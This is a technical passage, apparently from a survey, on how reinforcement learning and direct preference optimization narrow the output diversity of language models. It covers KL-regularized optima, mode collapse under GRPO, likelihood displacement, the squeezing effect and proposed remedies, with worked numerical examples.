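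In a companion theorem, Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep the proportions they had in the initial policy. This agrees with the formula for the optimum. Wang and colleagues find nearly the same condition for each next token, except that a token whose probability has reached zero can stay at zero.

A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can fall so low that recovery is impractical. Suppose drift has left A at 99.9% and B at 0.1%. At β = 0.001, the exact gradient of the penalized objective raises the log-odds of B by only about 0.00001 per step of size 1. At that rate, multiplying B's odds by 2.7 would take roughly 90,000 steps. This may be why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with ordinary KL regularization settled on the random integer that was less likely under the original model, even though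 no value of β makes that outcome optimal.

### Is expected reward itself the cause?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* goes further than these theorems. It argues that collapse follows from maximizing expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or KL penalty. Its starting point is the same calculation as in the example. Under exact gradient ascent, with a(i) for answer i's advantage,

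rate of change of log[π(i)/π(j)] = π(i) a(i) − π(j) a(j).

For A and B, this is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The paper describes a feedback loop in which a common answer gets a larger update, which makes it more common and its next update larger still.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. With equal rewards, the advantages shrink as errors disappear, so the loop weakens as it runs. In the example, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% only triples the ratio, which is much slower than the exponential divergence the paper describes. The natural gradient maximizes the same expected reward without changing the ratio, so the problem comes from combining the objective with the usual way of updating logits. Expected reward doesn't depend on how probability is split between A and B, so it does nothing to correct the drift.

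The claim about KL penalties conflicts with Dang and colleagues' companion theorem. According to the paper, its formula holds as long as the objective remains expected return, but a KL penalty changes the objective by adding a term that pulls A and B back toward their original ratio.

When rewards differ, expected reward favors a single answer, so the collapse is part of the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that, without a KL penalty, this is true even if the model has explored every alternative.

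As a remedy, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by that answer's current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. The probabilities can then settle in proportion to the rewards, so A and B would each have 50%. In GRPO, the method estimates an answer's probability by its share of the group. If A appears four times among eight answers and B once, their rewards become 2 and 8. The method requires a definition of which answers count as the same outcome. If the outcome is the final number in a mathematics solution, the method doesn't protect different ways of reaching that number.

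The clearest test used a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarding regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region. The modified version covered them all, and its distance from the reward-proportional target was about one-ninth of GRPO's. On a four-dimensional grid, the modification reduced that distance by only about 30%.

The grid result is not clear evidence of excess collapse, because the target was not GRPO's own optimum. All the methods had an entropy bonus. If that bonus applied to individual moves, as is usual, the optimum would favor regions far from the starting corner, because many different routes reach them. Without calculating that optimum, we can't tell how much of GRPO's concentration was excess.

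### Narrowing on unsolved questions

The best evidence of excess collapse in language models comes from Song and colleagues. They recorded every answer that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B gave during training and compared them with an equal number of samples from each starting model. The training questions came from two sets, one of 7,500 easier questions and one of 3,840 medium-difficulty questions.

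The models in training at first solved more questions at least once than the starting models did, but they eventually fell behind. The KL-regularized optimum can't explain this, because it never makes correct answers less likely than they are under the reference policy. If every policy in a run met that condition, the run would, on average, solve at least as many questions as the starting model with the same number of samples. The policies must therefore have become worse at some of the training questions.

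The narrowing described earlier, on questions the models had never solved, also belongs to the first bracket of the accounting identity. All the answers to those questions were wrong and earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from solved questions. If so, it arose from parameters the questions share.

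These results call for caution because the trained and starting models may have left different questions unsolved, which would affect the averages. Training may also have removed malformed answers, which would count as a loss of variety without being a real one.

Song and colleagues tried to counter the narrowing with a bonus for final answers that the model had rarely given. The simplest version helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. A revised version gave a positive signal for rare answers and a negative one for common ones, and another penalized repeated answers within a batch. In averages over three runs, both beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all pass@k measures. These methods change the objective, so the gains don't show how much of the original diversity loss went beyond what the optimum implies.

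The Olmo checkpoints allow a similar comparison, although Karouzos and colleagues did not frame their results this way. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct version lost nearly half of the embedding distance among its correct GSM8K solutions. If the reward depended only on correctness, the filtered model would have lost none, so the whole loss would be excess. This is an inference, because other rewards in the training mix may have favored a particular style.

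### Sampling from sharpened base models

Another group of studies compares trained policies with a distribution that needs no reward at all. Power sampling draws whole answers in proportion to

π₀(y)^α,

with α above 1, so that probable answers become more probable still. This is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward equal to the answer's own log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1). It is not the optimum for correctness. In the example, α = 4 gives the wrong answer 71%, A 29% and B 0.1%, because the wrong answer was the most probable to begin with.

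*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used MCMC to sample from a sharpened version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's distribution. The sampler's pass@k was higher than GRPO's and matched the base model's at large k, where GRPO fell behind. Sharpening can therefore improve accuracy without losing as much coverage as GRPO does. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much more diversity GRPO loses than its own optimum implies. MCMC also explores long texts slowly, so the sampler may have kept some diversity by not fully reaching its target distribution.

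*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) trained a model toward the sharpened distribution instead of sampling from it. Modest fine-tuning raised pass@k, even though the target distribution is more concentrated than the base model's. So training toward a narrow target can make useful answers easier to find, at least early in training.

Papers disagree about how closely a sharpened base model resembles a trained one. *Power-SMC* (2026) starts from the view that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers that were already likely under the base model, and cites evidence that sampling alone can match it on reasoning tests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found a large gap. On MATH-500, power sampling with α = 4 improved single-attempt accuracy by 2.35 to 3.50 points for three base models, but the models trained with reinforcement learning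 were still about 8 to 12 points ahead. On AIME 2025, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 9.58% to 13.75%, almost the same as the 13.33% from always taking the most probable next token.

If sharpening doesn't reproduce the trained policy's accuracy, it is also a poor estimate of the diversity the policy should have had. For verifiable rewards, the filtered model is a better comparison, and sampling from it often takes less compute because it only requires checking the base model's answers.

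### Graded rewards

Nobody has made a comparable case for RLHF. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity relative to SFT, but a reward model whose scores make the optimum narrow would explain this equally as well as excess collapse. The stories about Elias and lighthouses could also have either cause. A modest reward for such stories could make them dominate the optimum, or drift during training could make them common without any such reward.

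Telling these explanations apart would require the reward model, the reference policy and β from the same training run. Researchers could sample many answers to a story prompt from the reference policy, weight them by exp(R/β), and compare the variety of meaning in the weighted set with that in the trained policy's answers. If the scores had a standard deviation of twice β, about 55 reference samples would be equivalent to one from the optimum, so a few thousand samples per prompt would give a rough estimate. At the very small values of β common in practice, a few top-scoring samples would carry most of the weight, and the estimate would be a poor guide to the rest of the distribution.

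## Where does probability go during direct preference optimization?

DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons as RLHF, but its loss depends on only two answers per prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, and the lost probability then goes to answers outside that pair. Whether variety falls depends on which answers gain probability.

### A loss that depends on a gap

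The derivation, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the KL-regularized optimum, where an answer's reward equals β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] plus β log Z. The usual model of preference data, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that annotators choose answer w over answer l with probability σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ is the logistic function. The term β log Z is the same for both answers and cancels. The loss for a pair is then

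−log σ(m), where m = β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)],

and its gradient is

−β [1 − σ(m)] × [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)].

The factor 1 − σ(m) weakens the update only slowly as the gap grows. At β = 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 only after the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In long answers, small changes in probability at many tokens can produce such an increase.

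Suppose the reference policy gives ten answers a probability of 10% each, and the data contains one pair. All three of these outcomes make the chosen answer 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss, 0.49 at β = 0.1 (down from 0.69):

| Chosen | Rejected | The other eight answers | Effective number of answers | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 12.4% each | 8.3 | 0.19 |
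| 1% | 0.01% | one at 92%, seven at 1% | 1.6 | 1.86 |
| 92% | 0.92% | 0.9% each | 1.6 | 1.85 |

An explicit reverse-KL penalty would favor the first outcome over the other two, but the DPO loss doesn't. If the eight unpaired answers have equal rewards, the second outcome cannot be a KL-regularized optimum, because the optimum would keep them equally likely. The DPO loss would enforce this equality only if the annotators' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and the data compared all the answers with one another, but preference datasets often have just one pair per prompt.

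### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the training loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary. They gave three models a statement and asked whether they would say it, with a one-token reply. After brief SFT, each DPO run trained on a single prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training, averaged over up to ten prompts:

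| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
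| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so gains in their probability are harmless. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability too. Models that skipped SFT gave similar results. The drops in probability may overstate the lasting effect, because some could have reversed by the end of training.

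### Why similar answers make it worse

At each position, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Every token has its own list, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens' logits by moving the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

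A simplified case shows how "yes" can win. Suppose training moves the hidden embedding along one coordinate, where the unembedding of "no" is −1, that of "never" is −2 and that of "yes" is +1. The difference between "no" and "never" is +1, so the embedding moves in the positive direction, which favors "yes":

| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | Odds of No over Never | Effective number of answers |
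|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 17 to 1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.1% | 46% | 46 to 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.1% | 86% | 126 to 1 | 1.5 |

The loss falls throughout, although "no" keeps losing probability. Variety first rises and then falls.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let S(w) be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and S(l) the sum along the rejected one. The score is

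S(w) · S(l) − S(w) · S(w).

They trained models on subsets of 512 preference pairs from different parts of the CHES score's range. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in higher-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. The CHES score doesn't measure only similarity in meaning, though. Pairs with a long rejected answer also tend to score high, because hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products.

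### Training on refusals reduced refusals

The most serious example of harmful displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request from the SORRY-Bench test. They ranked refusals above compliance, using labels from a judge model, and used a reward model to choose between answers of the same type. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

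After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the result.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does this much damage. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless for that task. A math problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement away from one is harmful.

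### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation, based on the part of the gradient that pushes the rejected answer down. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the third. The step changes each logit as follows:

- The leader's logit rises by 0.6.
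- The middle token's logit rises by 0.3.
- The rejected token's logit falls by 0.9.

The new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The middle token loses probability, although it was not directly penalized, because the most likely token's logit rose more. The effective number of tokens falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

The effect persists even when the rejected token starts with almost no probability. With starting probabilities of 0.66, 0.339 and 0.001, the same step against the third token produces about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002. A step against the most probable token has the opposite effect. It changes the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and the effective number rises to 2.7. The squeezing effect therefore depends on where the rejected answers come from, because answers written by people or another model are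 often improbable under the model being trained, whereas its own samples tend to be more probable.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on models that handle images and text, also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers the model would hardly ever give. DPO's weighting doesn't screen these out, because m measures change relative to the reference policy. At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, so an easy negative gets the same weight of 0.5 as a common mistake.

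Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the average log-probability fell for almost every kind of answer they tracked, including chosen answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's top token at every position in each chosen answer. In one experiment this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. The top tokens had become much more likely, but they did not necessarily form a good answer. Squeezing was stronger after longer SFT before DPO, as the theory predicts for a model whose predictions are already concentrated.

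### When the terms cancel

The squeezing example leaves out the push toward the chosen answer. If the two answers differ at a single token and share all the text before it, the model uses one set of probabilities, π, for both. Writing e(w) and e(l) for lists with a 1 at the chosen or rejected token and 0 elsewhere, the combined push on the logits is proportional to

[e(w) − π] − [e(l) − π] = e(w) − e(l).

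The terms in π, which cause the squeezing, cancel, so only the logits of the two paired tokens change. In the example, suppose the middle token is chosen and the last is rejected. Raising the chosen token's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected token's logit by 1 changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, so the chosen token gains probability and the token that was most likely loses some.

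Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, the chosen token's probability can't fall if the hidden embedding is held fixed. The embedding must therefore have changed in their one-token results, so squeezing can't account for them. Ren and Sutherland accept that the terms cancel for identical contexts but argue that squeezing still dominates for dissimilar ones.

Most chosen and rejected answers diverge. Suppose the chosen lighthouse story begins with "Smugglers" and the rejected one with "Dear". From the second word on, the model predicts each story from different preceding text. After "Dear", the update therefore lowers the probability of the rejected story's next word without a matching term raising the chosen story's, and it concentrates probability on the most likely alternative continuation.

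If the model had separate logits for every context, this squeezing would affect only stories that begin with "Dear", and the chosen story's probability could still only rise. A real network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so an update that lowers the probability of one text can also lower the probability of others. Displacement in long answers therefore depends on shared parameters, even if squeezing causes much of it.

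Sharing also works across training examples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update can raise the likelihood of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, these side effects interfere with one another, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. This is compatible with the one-prompt experiments, which show that displacement can happen without interference between examples but don't rule out that interference contributes to it.

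### Remedies

In the refusal experiment, refusal rates rose instead of falling when Razin and colleagues removed the most similar training pairs and kept only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. The 5% subset contained only about 18 pairs. Each run made a single pass over its data, so the filtered run had far fewer updates, which may explain part of its advantage over the run on the full dataset.

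Another remedy adds an SFT term, −λ log π(w), to the loss, with weight λ. This term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up. In the refusal experiment, it also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. A variant called DPOP adds its correction only when the chosen answer's log-probability falls below its initial value.

These terms help keep the chosen answer probable, but they don't preserve variety. An SFT term with one chosen answer per prompt has the same narrow target as ordinary SFT on one demonstration. With a large enough λ, training could produce the third outcome in the ten-answer table instead of the second, which would avoid displacement but leave the distribution just as narrow.

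Ren and Sutherland change the SFT stage instead, training on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers were then more probable when DPO began to lower their probability, and squeezing was weaker. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time and Claude 60%, up from 47% for both judges before DPO. SFT on two answers per prompt might also preserve more variety, but win rates don't measure variety.

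Changing the divergence is less promising than the mode-seeking account implies. The ordinary DPO loss stays the same if the chosen answer (w) and the rejected answer (l) both become half as likely. In the forward-KL version of f-DPO, the gap depends on 1/u(l) − 1/u(w), where u is an answer's probability relative to the reference policy. Once u(w) is larger than u(l), halving both doubles this gap and lowers the loss. With a chi-squared divergence, the gap depends on u(w) − u(l), so halving both would then raise the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for divergences whose losses resist displacement.

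Sampling both the preferred and rejected answers from the model being trained should reduce squeezing, but it doesn't reliably prevent harm. The refusal pairs came from the same models that DPO then trained, and refusal rates still fell sharply.

Later papers still treat displacement as an unsolved problem. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that repetitive footage worsens displacement in models that process video, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes asymmetric constraints for models that process images. For text, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a two-level optimization. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and suggests using ambiguous pairs only as evidence about which direction improves the model, without directly widening the gap between their answers. The two 2024 papers tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their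 results don't establish how large the effect is in today's much larger models.

### Does displacement reduce diversity?

Displacement describes only the change in the chosen answers' probability, so it can't show by itself whether variety rose or fell. In the one-token experiment, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 while variants of the same word gained probability. If three variants shared the lost probability equally, the effective number of tokens would rise from about 1.1 to 3.3, but nearly every reply would still mean yes. Token entropy would therefore rise sharply while semantic diversity barely changed.

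Harmful displacement can make the mix of answers more balanced. After DPO, Gemma refused less often, which brought its answers closer to an equal split between refusal and compliance. But this split is across all requests, and the model may have become more consistent on each individual request.

The rise in top-token probabilities that Ren and Sutherland measured is the closest evidence of narrowing, because a more probable top token usually means lower entropy at that position. But they measured it at positions in the chosen answers, which the trained model might rarely write. The result also doesn't show whether sampled answers would differ in meaning.

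Other studies measured diversity without tracking displacement. Token entropy fell during Zephyr's DPO stage, and DPO removed much more semantic diversity from Olmo 3's Instruct version than from its Think version. Squeezing could have contributed to either result, but so could a preference for typical text or an already narrow optimum.

Researchers could adapt the CHES experiment to test whether displacement causes collapse. They could train copies of one SFT model on equally large sets of pairs with low, medium and high scores, matched for answer length and quality, stop each run at the same loss, and record the change in the chosen answers' log-probability. They would then sample many answers to new prompts from each model, and measure token entropy and the number of distinct meanings among the good answers. If displacement causes collapse, the number of distinct meanings should fall most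 in the models trained on high-score pairs. A further run with an SFT term could test whether protecting the chosen answers preserves those meanings or only concentrates probability on different text.
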